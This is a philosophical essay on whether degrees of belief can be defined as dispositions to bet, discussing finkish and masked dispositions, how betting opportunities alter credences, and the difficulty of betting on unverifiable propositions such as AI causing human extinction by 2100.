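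An obvious worry is that the analysis is circular. A monk who came to want money might also come to believe different things, through wishful thinking for example, so we have to stipulate that his credences stay fixed, which uses the notion of credence to explain credence. Elliott answers with a robot that has a see-through casing and two compartments in its head, labelled "bel" and "des". Observers can hold the physical state of one compartment fixed while they vary the other, even before they know which beliefs the state amounts to. This avoids the circle, at least for the robot. Elliott admits that human brains are messier, and that the most we should expect to find in them is states that roughly fit a theory of rational choice.

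His proposal also differs considerably from the hypothetical-bet analysis. It identifies a credence by what an inner state would cause when combined with many different desires, including some the person may never have. A betting rate is only one of the things such a state would produce.

### Denying that the glass is disposed to break

A few philosophers have defended the simple conditional analysis against all these examples. Choi and Lars Gundersen say that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed to break when struck without its packing, and it would break then. They treat the sorcerer's glass the same way. Choi also says that the Styrofoam dish is disposed to break when struck as long as the Hater is nearby. On these accounts, each object has the disposition exactly when the conditional is true. So that the packed glass still counts as fragile, Choi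 uses the idea of a disposition-specific stimulus, which for fragility is being struck when no finks, maskers or mimickers are present.

Hájek agrees that the sorcerer's glass is not disposed to break when struck, but he has a different reason. Since the glass would respond to the spell, he says, it is disposed to turn into a sturdy glass and survive. It is fragile all the same. Hájek concludes that "fragile" does not mean "disposed to break when struck", a phrase that hardly anyone uses outside philosophy. So far as finks go, he thinks, the simple conditional analysis is correct for the philosophers' phrase and wrong for the everyday word. (He rejects it even for the phrase on other grounds, which concern things that might not do what they are disposed to do.)

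The main objection to all three rests on Lewis's premise that duplicates have the same dispositions. *Improving Bird's Antidotes* (2003) defends the conditional analysis against the packed glass but concedes that the example would succeed if dispositions were intrinsic. Hájek denies that dispositions are intrinsic, saying that a match in his kitchen is disposed to light but an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not. Lewis was not wholly consistent on this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he was tempted to say about the packed glass what Choi and Gundersen say, even though an unpacked duplicate is plainly disposed to break when struck.

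Choi and Gundersen also have to say what counts as interference. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* argues that Choi's list of excluded factors will either be incomplete or rely circularly on the concept of fragility, which it is meant to help explain. It adds that Gundersen appeals to standard conditions without specifying them. Turyn objects that no list could be long enough if the laws of nature involve chance, because a glass might then survive a fall by luck, with nothing protecting it.

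We can now see what this defence would mean for credence. Let A again be the proposition that nobody will ever offer Ada a bet on A. The following claims cannot all be true:

1. Ada's credence in A is 0.95.
2. A credence of 0.95 in A is a disposition to bet on A at 0.95 when one can bet on it and be paid.
3. The simple conditional analysis is correct for this disposition.
4. If Ada could bet on A and be paid, her betting rate would be 0.

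Martin and Lewis would reject claim 3. Choi, Gundersen and Hájek keep it in cases of this sort, so they have to say either that Ada has no such credence or that credence is not this disposition. The hypothetical-bet analysis fails whoever is right, since claims 1 and 4 are enough to refute it. But the dispute affects what a defender of the analysis can try next. If Lewis is right, the defender can keep identifying credences with dispositions to bet and look for a better account of dispositions, such as Lewis's reformed analysis, which supposes that the thing keeps the property underlying its disposition. If Choi, Gundersen and Hájek are right, a better account of dispositions will not help.

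On their view, it is much more plausible to give up claim 2 than claim 1, as the hypnotist case shows. It is easy to accept that a match's disposition to light depends on the air around it. By the same reasoning, Ada with a hypnotist nearby is not disposed to bet on rain at 0.80, while her duplicate without one is. But the hypnotist has not done anything, and it would be very odd if the two women differed in how confident they are of rain. If dispositions to bet depend on a person's surroundings in this way, her credence must be something other than a disposition to bet.

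A defender could follow Choi and narrow claim 2, so that a credence of 0.95 is a disposition to bet at 0.95 when one can bet and nothing interferes. This handles the hypnotist, since we can consider the case without him. It does not work for A, because Ada would keep her opinion only if she overlooked her chance to bet. Even for rain, the defender has to explain "nothing interferes" without defining it as "nothing makes her betting rate differ from her credence".

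## How a chance to bet changes the odds a person accepts

Rabinowicz and Eriksson think that finkish and masked credences are ordinary, although the examples so far have relied on a hypnotist, a religious scruple or a proposition about betting itself. This matters because such credences would do little harm to a betting theory if they were rare. In their 2014 paper and a longer version, *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (2013), they argue that betting on a proposition, or merely having the chance to, often changes how likely the bettor thinks it is. They consider this a more serious problem for the theory than a dislike of gambling, which shows only that some people's bets, in some situations, fail to reveal what they believe.

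### Bets that affect the result

Ada is usually asleep by midnight, and her credence that she will be tonight is 0.90. (Her numbers in this section are also invented.) But if she bought a bet on it, she would lie in bed trying to fall asleep, which tends to keep people awake. She thinks the probability would then be only 0.60, so she would pay at most 60p for a bet that pays £1 if she is asleep by midnight. The example comes from Hájek, and Rabinowicz and Eriksson use it to show that trying to win a bet can make a person more likely to lose it.

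Now suppose she sells the bet, and must pay £1 if she falls asleep in time. People can't fall asleep at will, but they can usually keep themselves awake for a while, and selling the bet would give Ada a reason to. If this lowered the probability that she is asleep by midnight to 0.20, she would sell the bet for anything over 20p. She would be willing to either buy or sell it at 30p, 40p or 50p, so all of these bets are fair for her. Since their ratios differ, she has no betting rate, and none of the fair prices is near 90p.

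A bet can also affect the result when the bettor isn't trying to win it. Someone who bets that she will be happy next week may spend the week worrying about her money, or the thought of winning may cheer her up. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, describes a snooker player whose credence is 0.20 that he will pot a ball. He may still refuse to stake £1,000 on it at four to one because the pressure could make him miss, though another player might play better under it. De Finetti's advice to keep the prizes small helps in such cases because small sums cause little worry, excitement or pressure.

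### Bets on one's own acts

The effect is strongest when a person bets on something she can choose to do. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that a theory of decision should contain no probabilities for the acts a person is choosing between. One of his reasons was that she has no use for them, because she will choose the act she likes best, however probable it is. The other was that whether she accepts a bet on her own act depends on how much she would gain, not on the odds.

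Suppose Ada can walk to work or take the bus, and the bus is worth £4 more to her. Someone offers to sell her a bet for £10 that pays £15 if she walks. If she buys it and walks, she makes £5 on the bet and loses the £4 benefit of the bus, so she ends up £1 better off than if she had taken the bus without betting. A £6 bet for £4 has the same ratio of price to stake, two thirds, but she would make only £2 on it, which is too little to make walking worthwhile. A £100 bet for £90 has a much worse ratio but would still be worth buying, because she would make £10.

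In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz uses the first two of these bets to reconstruct Spohn's argument. Ada would also gladly sell any of the three, since she could keep the price and take the bus. The £15 bet and the £100 bet are therefore both fair for her, at ratios of 0.67 and 0.90. Because these ratios differ, she has no single betting rate for walking, and if credences are betting rates, she has no credence that she will walk.

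Rabinowicz objects that this assumes Ada is certain she would walk if she bought the bet. She could buy the bet without deciding to walk, and she may know from past mornings that she might not go through with it. If she thinks there is only an even chance that she would walk, the £15 bet is a bad buy, because she is as likely to end up £10 behind as £1 ahead. Spohn can hardly insist that she is certain, because if people have no credences in the acts they are choosing between, they cannot be certain which one they will choose.

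A weaker form of the argument still holds, because a larger prize can make up for the doubt. At a price of £10, a £50 bet on walking is a good buy even if Ada has only an even chance of going through with it, since she would be either £36 ahead or £10 behind. So if someone offers her this bet, she will expect to buy it and think it much more likely that she will walk. Her price then reflects this raised credence, not the one she had before the offer.

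But Rabinowicz points out that, in this form, the argument applies equally to everything Ada might do next month or next year. Spohn considered his own remark that he was very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He took it to mean that he was unlikely to face a choice in which shorts would be best, for instance because the weather had turned warm or someone had offered him 1,000 marks to wear them. That account fits the remark about shorts, but it works less well for walking to work. Ada knows that she will face that choice every morning next month and that she will walk on some mornings but not others, so it is hard to believe that she has no opinion about how often she will walk.

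A defender can protect credences about future acts by supposing that Ada would forget each bet as soon as she made it, so the bet would give her no reason to walk. This doesn't help with an act she is choosing now, because she has no time to forget the bet before she acts. The defender could therefore keep Spohn's conclusion for present choices and reject it for later ones. Rabinowicz and Eriksson reply that the more outlandish the supposition has to be, the less plausible it is that betting explains what credences are.

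Spohn also extended his principle to events that depend on a person's acts. Suppose Ada thinks she will be late with probability 0.60 if she walks and 0.10 if she takes the bus. If her overall credence that she will be late is 0.30, we can work out her credence that she will walk:

> (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.40.

So if she can have no credence that she will walk, she can have none that she will be late. Likewise, someone who thinks her present choice could even slightly affect whether AI causes human extinction by 2100 (call this proposition E) would have no credence in E while she was choosing. For example, a researcher choosing between two safety projects would have no credence in E until she had chosen. This seems a good reason to reject the principle, at least as a claim about what people can believe.

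Philosophers disagree about assigning probabilities to the acts a person is currently choosing between. Levi, in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, says that he and Spohn consider such probabilities useless in deliberation, but that neither calls them incoherent without further assumptions. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the betting argument and the other arguments against such probabilities. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, trace some of the dispute to differences in terminology. Small prizes would weaken the betting argument, since a few pence won't make Ada walk when she prefers the bus by £4. But a few pence would be enough if she were nearly indifferent, and people find those choices hardest to predict.

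### What an offer reveals

Most of what people have opinions about is beyond their control, but a chance to bet on it can still tell them something. Let A now be the proposition that a certain horse won this afternoon's race. Ada hasn't heard the result, and her credence in A is 0.5. A bookie, who may have heard it, is more likely to sell bets on the horse if it lost. Ada thinks he will offer to sell her one with probability 0.2 if A is true and 0.6 if A is false. If he does offer, her credence becomes

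> P(A | he offers to sell) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.

She would therefore pay no more than 25p for a £1 bet on the horse, although a moment earlier she thought it as likely as not that the horse had won.

If the bookie wants to buy the bet from Ada, she should suspect the opposite. Suppose the probability that he offers to buy is 0.6 if A is true and 0.2 if it is false. An offer to buy would then raise her credence in A to 0.75, so she would sell for no less than 75p. Since she would pay at most 25p when he offers to sell, no single price would make her willing both to buy and to sell, and so she has no fair bet on A, unlike in the sleep and walking example, where she had too many.

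Rees thinks a sensible person should always leave a gap like this between her buying and selling prices, in case someone better informed makes her an offer. He adds that betting odds and credences would then match only in people who think they know everything.

Rabinowicz and Eriksson list three other ways a bet can carry information. If Ada proposes the bet and the bookie accepts, she has reason to think he knows something she doesn't, just as when he makes the offer. She can also learn about herself. If she offers people a bet on whether she enjoys taking risks, her offer is some evidence that she does. And if she is confident that she is not a gambler but accepts a bet on whether she is one, she has reason to be less confident.

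### When a bet is acceptable

Ada's chance to bet and the bet itself can both affect her price, and Rabinowicz and Eriksson combine them in one condition. Let b be her buying a bet on A with price C and stake S, and let O be the proposition that she has an opportunity to do so. When she decides whether to buy, she knows that O is true, so she should use her credences given O. She also needs to know how likely she is to win if she buys, which is her credence that A would be true if she did. Philosophers write "if b were so, A would be so" as b □→ A. Her expected gain from buying is therefore

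> S × P(b □→ A | O) − C.

This is zero or more just in case

> C/S ≤ P(b □→ A | O).

In words, a bet is acceptable if its rate is no higher than her credence that A would be true if she made the bet, given that she has the chance to make it. (The calculation assumes that either A or not-A would be true if she bet. Stalnaker's account of counterfactuals guarantees this, and Lewis's does not.)

Suppose that Ada's flatmate offers to sell her a bet that pays £1 if she is asleep by midnight. Her credence that she will be starts at 0.90. The offer makes her suspect that he is planning a party, which lowers her credence to 0.70. If she bought the bet, trying to win it would lower the probability further, to 0.50. She should therefore pay no more than 50p for the bet, which is 40p less than her original credence would suggest. The offer accounts for 20p of that difference and the effect of betting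 for the other 20p.

Two assumptions together reduce the right-hand side to her plain credence in A. If she thinks that buying the bet would have no effect on whether A is true, then

> P(b □→ A | O) = P(A | O).

And if the opportunity to bet tells her nothing about A, then

> P(A | O) = P(A).

When both assumptions hold, she should buy at any rate up to P(A). If either fails, her highest rate will normally differ from her credence. The two can still match by luck, for example when an offer makes A seem less likely but buying the bet would make A more likely by the same amount.

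The condition assumes that a winner gets paid, so for Ada's bet on E, the opportunity in O must be an opportunity to bet and be paid if she wins. The causal assumption is then easy to accept, because Ada's bet is very unlikely to make AI more or less dangerous. Whether the evidential assumption is plausible depends on who is offering to pay her and what she can infer from that about the future.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

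The condition assumes one side of a dispute about rational choice, between evidential and causal decision theory. Suppose Ada's credence that she is not a gambler is 0.90, but would fall to 0.50 if she found herself accepting a bet on it. Someone offers her, for 70p, a bet that pays £1 if she is not a gambler, and the offer itself gives her no evidence about whether she is one. Under evidential decision theory, her choice counts as evidence, so she should use the credence she would have if she accepted. Her expected gain is then 50p − 70p = −20p, and she should refuse. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of her choice count. One bet would not turn her into a gambler, so she should use 0.90. Her expected gain is then 90p − 70p = 20p, and she should buy.

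On the causal theory, then, her highest price for this bet is 90p, which matches her credence, so the example is no objection to the hypothetical-bet analysis. Rabinowicz and Eriksson acknowledge this, and say the same of the bet on whether she enjoys risks. Their condition follows the causal theory because it uses P(b □→ A | O), her credence that A would be true if she bet, given that she has the chance to. A supporter of the evidential theory would replace this with P(A | b and O), her credence in A given that she has the chance to bet and takes it.

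The cases with the bookie don't depend on this dispute. If the bookie offers the bet, Ada learns whatever his offer reveals before she chooses. If Ada offers it, there is no bet unless he accepts, so on either theory she should consider how likely she is to win given that he accepts.

Even on the causal theory, considering the bet about gambling can change the price Ada should pay for it. Before she decides, she may notice that she is strongly inclined to accept. This inclination is evidence about herself, and on the causal theory she should take it into account. A price she had fixed in advance, based on her original credence, could then be too high.

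The Sleeping Beauty puzzle raises the same issue. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, erasing her memory in between. Each time, they offer her an even-odds bet on heads. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, say that she should refuse even if her credence in heads is a half. If she accepts a £10 bet each time she wakes, she wins £10 on heads and loses £20 on tails, an average loss of £5. But Rabinowicz and Eriksson report an argument that this reasoning presupposes evidential decision theory. Accepting now is a sign that she will also accept at any other awakening, but does not cause her to. If she ignores the other bet because she can't influence it, this one has an expected gain of zero, so even odds are fair given her credence of a half.

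### The credence held after the offer

Bradley and Leitgeb think that when an offer changes a person's mind, the odds she accepts still match her credence. They imagine a bet on heads that is available only if the coin has already landed tails. Anyone who knows this will refuse the bet at any odds, but once she gets the offer she will also be nearly certain that the coin landed tails, so her odds and her credence change together. In the same way, the bookie's offer lowers Ada's credence in the horse to 0.25, and she will pay 25p. On this view, a person's behaviour depends on the credence she has when she acts.

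Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that the analysis is supposed to cover the credences people have before anyone offers them a bet, and that someone who offers bets to find out what people think wants to know those prior credences. This seems right. When nobody has offered Ada a bet, her credence in the horse is 0.5, and that may decide whether she buys champagne on her way to dinner with the horse's owner. But the hypothetical-bet analysis gives her a credence of 0.25, because that is the rate at which she would buy if the bookie made his offer.

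Bradley and Leitgeb wanted only a rule about which bets a person may rationally accept, given what she believes, not a way to save the analysis. For that purpose, it is reasonable to use the credence she has when the offer arrives.

An experimenter could work back from Ada's price to her earlier credence. She thinks the bookie is three times as likely to sell if the horse lost as if it won, so her odds of one to three after his offer imply even odds, or a credence of 0.5, before it. But the experimenter would have to know how likely she thinks the bookie is to sell in each case. Because these estimates are also credences, the correction can help measure credence, but a definition of credence that relied on it would be circular.

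The odds a person accepts can also differ from the credence she holds after the offer. Bradley and Leitgeb's example, Forgery, involves counterfeit banknotes. In a less fanciful example from Rabinowicz and Eriksson, a bookie asks Ada to agree to a bet on the horse and will tell her only afterwards whether she is buying or selling. He would make the same offer whatever the result of the race, so she learns nothing from it and her credence stays at 0.5. But she suspects that he knows the result. If he does, he will buy if the horse won and sell if it lost. At a price of 50p for a £1 bet, she would then lose 50p either way. At 30p she would lose 70p if the horse had won and 30p if it had lost, which again averages 50p. She should refuse at every price, so she has no betting rate even though she has a credence.

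### Interference as a fink or a mask

Rabinowicz and Eriksson themselves consider one more reply for the defender, based on the theory of dispositions. Perhaps Ada really is disposed to bet on the horse at 0.5, but the disposition is finkish, because the bookie's offer would give her information that removed it. With the bookie who names her side afterwards, she keeps the disposition throughout, but her suspicion of him masks it. The defender argues that the disposition exists because Ada would buy or sell at 50p if the chance to bet gave her no information about the race.

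The two philosophers find this proposal attractive and say that they are not sure how to respond, but they worry about how often it would have to apply. We can plausibly say that a wire is disposed to conduct even when a circuit breaker would stop it, because most wires have no such device. But a bookmaker could know more than the bettor about almost any proposition. If interference is normal, they say, we may question whether the dispositions exist at all. They add that even if the dispositions do exist, there is little point in identifying credences with them, since the idea was attractive because people's bets would make their credences observable.

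How common the interference is does not seem decisive. If a factory packed every glass it made, and nobody ever unpacked one, the glasses would still be fragile. We would have good reason to say so, because we know what would happen to a glass without its packing. It matters more whether we can separate the interference from the bet, as we can separate packing from a glass. We apparently can with the racing bets. Rabinowicz mentions offers from a random mechanism, and if Ada knew that a machine had picked her bet at random, she would have no reason to change her mind about the horse. So it is not far-fetched to say that she was disposed to bet at 0.5 all along.

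The reply is much less convincing for bets on sleep and on Ada's own acts. A bet that a machine had picked at random would be just as likely to keep her awake, and would give her as good a reason to walk to work. In these cases the interference comes from the prize she stands to win, and every bet must have a prize. She could show the supposed disposition only if she forgot the bet or if, as Sebastian Enqvist has proposed, someone made it on her behalf in another world.

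The complaint about observability also applies to the racing bets, and it can be taken further than Rabinowicz and Eriksson take it. The defender's thought experiment involves a chance to bet that gives Ada no information about the race. Whether it gives her any depends on what she already believes. Offers from a random machine give her none if she trusts it, but if she suspects that somebody has rigged it to sell bets on losing horses, they will affect her just as the bookie's did. An uninformative chance is one for which P(A | O) equals P(A), and that equality is a fact about her credences. A physicist can describe a circuit breaker, and remove it, without using the idea of a live wire, but the defender has no comparable way to describe the interference with Ada's bets, because explaining what an uninformative offer is requires mentioning credence.

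## Supposing payment after extinction or by an outside bookie

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated the mass of Saturn and put the odds at 11,000 to 1 that he was within one per cent of the truth. *Probably a discovery* (2011) points out that nobody was likely to find out in Laplace's lifetime whether he was right, so the bet makes sense only as a hypothetical one. Laplace wrote that the odds were 11,000 to 1, rather than that he would give those odds, which implies that he thought the bet fair in both directions.

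Later measurements proved Laplace right, so an heir could have collected. But no one could ever collect on a bet that a universal law of nature is true. Suppose a physicist buys a bet that no signal ever travels faster than light. A single faster signal would lose her the bet, but she could never win it by observing more signals, since the next one might be faster. *Subjective probability in science* (1993), a chapter of Patrick Maher's book *Betting on Theories*, points out that scientific theories in general go beyond the evidence for them. Newtonian mechanics had as much support as any theory is likely to get, and it still turned out not to be literally true. Even so, Bayesian philosophers of science hold that scientists have credences in theories, and that evidence confirms a theory by raising them. If those credences were rates in bets that the scientists could collect on, the physicist's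 credence in every law would be zero.

Ada's bet on E (that AI causes human extinction by 2100) resembles a bet on a law, but for a different reason. A law covers an unlimited number of cases, so the facts are never all in. The facts about E will all be in by 1 January 2101, but if E is true, nobody will be there to look at them.

### What de Finetti required of an event

De Finetti restricted what people could bet on. Flaminio, Godo and Hosni, in *Zero-probability and coherent betting*, quote his remark that for something to be an "event", the circumstances that would verify or disprove it must "have been fixed in advance". They take this to mean that a betting rate is meaningful only if the proposition is open now and the bettors know they will eventually learn whether it is true.

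They also prove that if nobody will ever be able to decide a proposition, its only coherent betting rate is zero, because anyone who pays more for a bet on it is sure to lose the money. The same goes for some propositions that people could find to be false but never true. Their example is the claim that an electron has a certain position and a certain energy, assuming an experimenter can learn either one but not both. A single measurement could refute this claim, but no measurement could establish it. Its betting rate must therefore be zero, although it would be natural to give it some positive probability. Flaminio and colleagues conclude that some probabilities can't be interpreted as betting rates.

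For human bettors, E is like the claim about the electron, which agrees with the earlier finding that Ada's rate for E with an ordinary bookmaker is zero. But the result for not-E depends on when the money changes hands. Ada's fair price for a £100 bet on not-E was £90 because she paid in advance and would lose the £90 if E came true. If she instead paid only when the bet was settled, she would lose nothing if E came true, because the bet would never be settled. She would then pay any price up to £100. Her rates for E and not-E would be 0 and 1, which obey the probability calculus, but she would have the same rates if her credence in E were 0.95.

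The timing of payment also explains an apparent disagreement about propositions that nobody can ever decide, such as the one about Caesar's hairs. According to Berkovitz, bets on them are never settled, so nobody loses money on them, and an incoherent set of rates is as safe as a coherent one. Flaminio and colleagues have the buyer pay first, so he loses his money at any rate above zero.

In his later work de Finetti preferred a way of measuring credence that does without a bookie. A person announces a number d for her credence and pays a penalty proportional to the square of the distance between d and the truth, which counts as 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. For Ada the expected penalty is proportional to

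> 0.10 × (1 − d)² + 0.90 × d²,

which is smallest when d is 0.10, so she does best by announcing her real credence. But somebody has to exact the penalty. If nobody can do so after extinction, the first term disappears and she does best by announcing zero. Berkovitz accordingly writes de Finetti's rule so that it applies only to verifiable events.

### Judgements of fairness, and paying first

Many philosophers who accept Dutch book arguments drop the requirement that somebody be able to settle the bets. Berkovitz lists Colin Howson, Peter Urbach and Geoffrey Hellman among those who think a Dutch book reveals an inconsistency in a person's attitudes, whether or not it ever costs her money. Howson and Urbach find the inconsistency in the betting rates she considers fair. The physicist can think that four to one on are fair odds for a bet on the law about signals even if nobody will ever settle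 the bet, much as someone can have a view about the fair price of a house that is not for sale.

This is a sensible way to treat laws, and it would work for E as well. But it differs from the hypothetical-bet analysis because it concerns what a person thinks of a bet rather than what she would do if she could make it. It is also natural to say that Ada considers odds of nine to one against E fair because her credence in E is 0.10, so her judgement is a poor candidate for explaining what her credence is.

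Another approach is to change the contract. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, contrast "Bob will die", which will be settled if it is true, with "Bob is immortal", which will be settled if it is false. To bet on Bob's immortality, they suggest, a trader could buy an asset that pays her a dollar at once, which she must return if he dies. The physicist could likewise bet on her law by paying 80p for a contract that gives her £1 immediately, which she must return if anyone ever detects a signal faster than light. She is 20p ahead until that happens and 80p behind afterwards. These are the gain and loss in an ordinary £1 bet at 80p, and it no longer matters that she can never win conclusively. A similar contract for extinction is called a prepaid bet. It repairs the analysis rather than supposing that the original bet pays out.

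The contract works only if a counterexample would come to light, and for some hypotheses none could. One is the claim that every atom of a certain kind, out of an unlimited supply, will eventually decay. No number of decays would prove it, and no observation would refute it, because an atom that has lasted a billion years might still decay tomorrow. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose replacing the bet with a game. In this case, an opponent would pick some atoms, the holder of the asset would name some dates, and the result would depend on whether each atom had decayed by one of those dates. They acknowledge that traders in such a market do not generally have a reason to push the price to their own credence. They also prove that once the hypotheses are complicated enough, no computable rule for valuing an asset will always settle at £1 for the true ones and at nothing for the false ones.

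### An all-knowing judge

Someone who wants to keep the ordinary contract can imagine an all-knowing judge who surveys every signal there will ever be and tells the physicist and her bookmaker whether any travelled faster than light. Both are alive to hear him, so one can pay the other. In the terms that Flaminio and colleagues use, the judge makes available a state of information that was out of reach, and if every such state is within reach, any proposition that is still open is an event. De Finetti might not have objected. Berkovitz reports that he called the notion of verifiability "often vague and illusive" and that his attitude to it left room for highly idealised kinds of verification.

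The physicist has to trust the judge completely, because otherwise her bet is about what he will announce. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe a similar problem in real prediction markets, where a question with no fixed way of being settled often turns into a question about whether somebody will prove the answer.

Judging Ada's bet takes less knowledge than judging the physicist's, since a camera in orbit could record that the cities were empty. But paying Ada is a separate problem, because a verdict delivered after extinction would not get her the £100. The physicist's bookmaker could pay her in the usual way once she had a verdict.

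An all-knowing judge could also give his verdict early, say in 2040, so that Ada could collect while she was alive. But if he announced that AI was going to kill everyone, people would try to stop it, and if they succeeded, he would have been wrong. An all-knowing judge cannot be wrong, so he could announce E only if the warning would fail to prevent E. Suppose that a public warning would prevent half of the extinctions that Ada thinks possible (the number is invented, like the others in her example). If she knew that such a judge existed, her credence in E and her betting rate would both be about 0.05.

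### Who collects the winnings

If the bet can be settled only after extinction, the winner can be paid only then. But if the winner is a living human being, humanity is not extinct and E is false. We could avoid this by changing the bet to cover disasters that kill nearly everyone, but Ada would then be betting on a different proposition, which she may well think more likely than E.

Matthew Dumbrell, the Londoner who bet on the end of the world in 1999, expected to collect his winnings in heaven. Whether this is consistent with extinction depends on what "extinction" means. If it means that no living member of the species is left, E can be true while Ada collects in an afterlife. If it means that there are no human persons anywhere, E is false as long as she exists to collect. On the first reading, E describes something much less dreadful than before, since everyone who died still exists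 in the afterlife. That alone should not alter her credence in E, because being less dreadful does not make an outcome more or less likely. However, an afterlife where bets are paid would suggest that somebody is in charge of the universe, and Ada might reasonably wonder whether that somebody would let AI kill everyone.

She might instead survive as a copy of her mind in a computer. If the copy is human, E is again false. If it is not, E can be true, but some of the futures in which it is true are ones that hardly anyone would call a catastrophe. For example, people might choose to move into computers with the help of AI, and the last human body might die peacefully in 2095. If such copying were possible, Ada's credence in E could be well above 0.10 even if she were no more worried about AI than she is now.

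On the least damaging reading, the money goes to a beneficiary other than the bettor. Suppose Ada cares about elephants, and her winnings go to an automated reserve that will feed a herd after humanity has gone. (Whether £100 is worth as much to her in that case is a separate matter.) No human has to survive, nothing supernatural happens, and E keeps its meaning. But many of the ways AI could kill everyone would also destroy the reserve. Suppose Ada thinks that, given E, there is a 40 per cent chance that the reserve would still be working. Her expected winnings from a £100 bet on E are then 0.10 × 0.40 × £100 = £4, so her rate is 0.04, because she is in effect betting both that E is true and that the reserve is still there to receive the money.

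The words "and be paid" are supposed to deal with this, since they tell us to suppose that the reserve would receive the money if E were true. But there are two ways to suppose it. We could discard the possibilities in which humanity dies and the reserve fails. These have a probability of 0.06, and what remains is 0.04 for E and 0.90 for not-E, so Ada's credence in E becomes

> 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.90) ≈ 0.043.

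Or we could keep every possibility and suppose that the reserve is indestructible in all of them. E then keeps its probability of 0.10, and £10 is the fair price. The defender of the analysis needs this second version. But in it Ada must be confident that the reserve would keep feeding elephants whatever a hostile AI did to the planet, and anyone who could guarantee that would have such unusual abilities that learning of them would change her other beliefs.

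### The outside bookie as evidence

Suppose the outside bookie is a visitor from another planet who promises to pay Ada's winnings to whatever she chooses. Even if he exists, Ada will pay him nothing if she has never heard of him or thinks he is a crank. If she thinks there is an even chance that he will keep his word, she will pay only £5 for a £100 bet on E, instead of £10. For her to pay £10, we have to suppose that she firmly believes in a being who can travel between stars, expects to outlast humanity if it goes extinct, and takes bets on whether it will.

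This would be the most astonishing thing she had ever learned, and it could easily bear on E. Perhaps civilisations that travel between stars have mastered AI without being destroyed by it, in which case the visitor is living proof that it can be done. Perhaps he would step in to help. Then again, he might himself be a machine that replaced its makers, or he might have come because his kind find dying worlds profitable. Let B be the proposition that such a bookie exists and is taking bets on E. By Bayes' theorem, Ada's credence in E after learning B is

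> P(E | B) = P(E) × P(B | E) / [P(E) × P(B | E) + P(not-E) × P(B | not-E)].

Suppose Ada thinks that such a bookie is more likely to turn up in worlds where humanity survives. She gives B a probability of 0.01 if E is false and 0.003 if E is true. Then

> P(E | B) = (0.10 × 0.003) / (0.10 × 0.003 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.0003 / 0.0093 ≈ 0.03.

Her fair price for the £100 bet is about £3. If the probabilities are the other way round, so that the bookie is likelier in worlds where humanity dies,

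> P(E | B) = (0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90 × 0.003) = 0.001 / 0.0037 ≈ 0.27,

and her fair price is about £27. Her credence in E is 0.10 in both cases, since we stipulated it, and the analysis returns 0.03 in one and 0.27 in the other.

Ada's belief that the bookie is very unlikely to exist doesn't help, because only the ratio of her two probabilities for B matters. Dividing both by a billion would leave the results the same. A less lopsided ratio than those in these examples would also distort her betting rate. For the rate to stay between 0.09 and 0.11, she must think the bookie between about 0.89 and 1.11 times as likely to exist if E is true as if it is false. It would be a strange coincidence if her opinions about visitors from space were that well balanced.

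As with the bet that nobody would offer, almost none of Ada's credence in E comes from the possibilities used in the analysis. In the first calculation she gives B a total probability of 0.0093, so her credence in E given that there is no such bookie is (0.10 − 0.0003) / 0.9907, or slightly more than 0.10.

### Three questions about Ada and the bookie

Three questions are easy to confuse here: what Ada would pay for the bet in the closest worlds where the bookie exists, how likely she now thinks E is on the assumption that he exists, and simply how likely she now thinks E is. An analysis of credence is supposed to answer the third question. The hypothetical-bet analysis uses the answer to the first instead, and the two calculations concerned the second.

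Berkovitz finds a similar distinction in de Finetti. On de Finetti's account, Ada's probability for E given B is the probability she gives E if she thinks that she will come to know B and nothing else. Berkovitz uses a separate counterfactual for the probability she would have given E if she had known B. The two probabilities are equal if, in the closest worlds where the bookie exists, Ada has learned that he exists, learned nothing else that matters, and updated by conditionalisation.

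But she might have learned much more. Suppose that in the closest such world the visitor's people landed in 1990, and Ada grew up hearing their stories of planets where AI had killed everyone. She would then pay £60 for the bet. This is compatible with her credence of 0.03 in E given B in the first calculation. That credence is an average over every kind of bookie she can imagine and everything they might tell her, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, and she may give very little weight to visitors with such alarming stories. The £60 reflects only what she would have heard from the visitors in the closest world.

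Which worlds are closest depends on what the actual world is like, including facts about distant planets that Ada knows nothing about. If those facts were different, the visitors in the closest worlds might bring good news instead, and her hypothetical rate would be 0.02. The hypothetical-bet analysis therefore has the odd result that her present credence in an AI catastrophe depends on what the nearest possible aliens are like, even if nothing in her head changes.

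### The bookie as a mere device

A defender can fairly object that this takes the bookie too seriously. We might explain what it means for the centre of the Sun to be about 15 million degrees by saying that a thermometer there would read that temperature. It would be silly to object that the thermometer would melt, or that the laws of physics would have to be different for it to survive. The defender says that the bookie is likewise just a device for talking about Ada's opinion of E, and that she isn't meant to draw conclusions from his existence.

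This is the best reply available, and it is right about what people intend when they bring in such a bookie. But someone who uses a device has to say which of its effects we should ignore. For the bookie to have no effect as evidence, Ada must think him exactly as likely to exist if E is true as if it is false:

> P(B | E) = P(B | not-E).

If both equal some number x above zero, Bayes' theorem gives 0.10x / (0.10x + 0.90x) = 0.10, as the defender wants. She must also be certain that he would pay after any sort of extinction. He must tell her nothing else that bears on E, and her betting must not change how likely E is.

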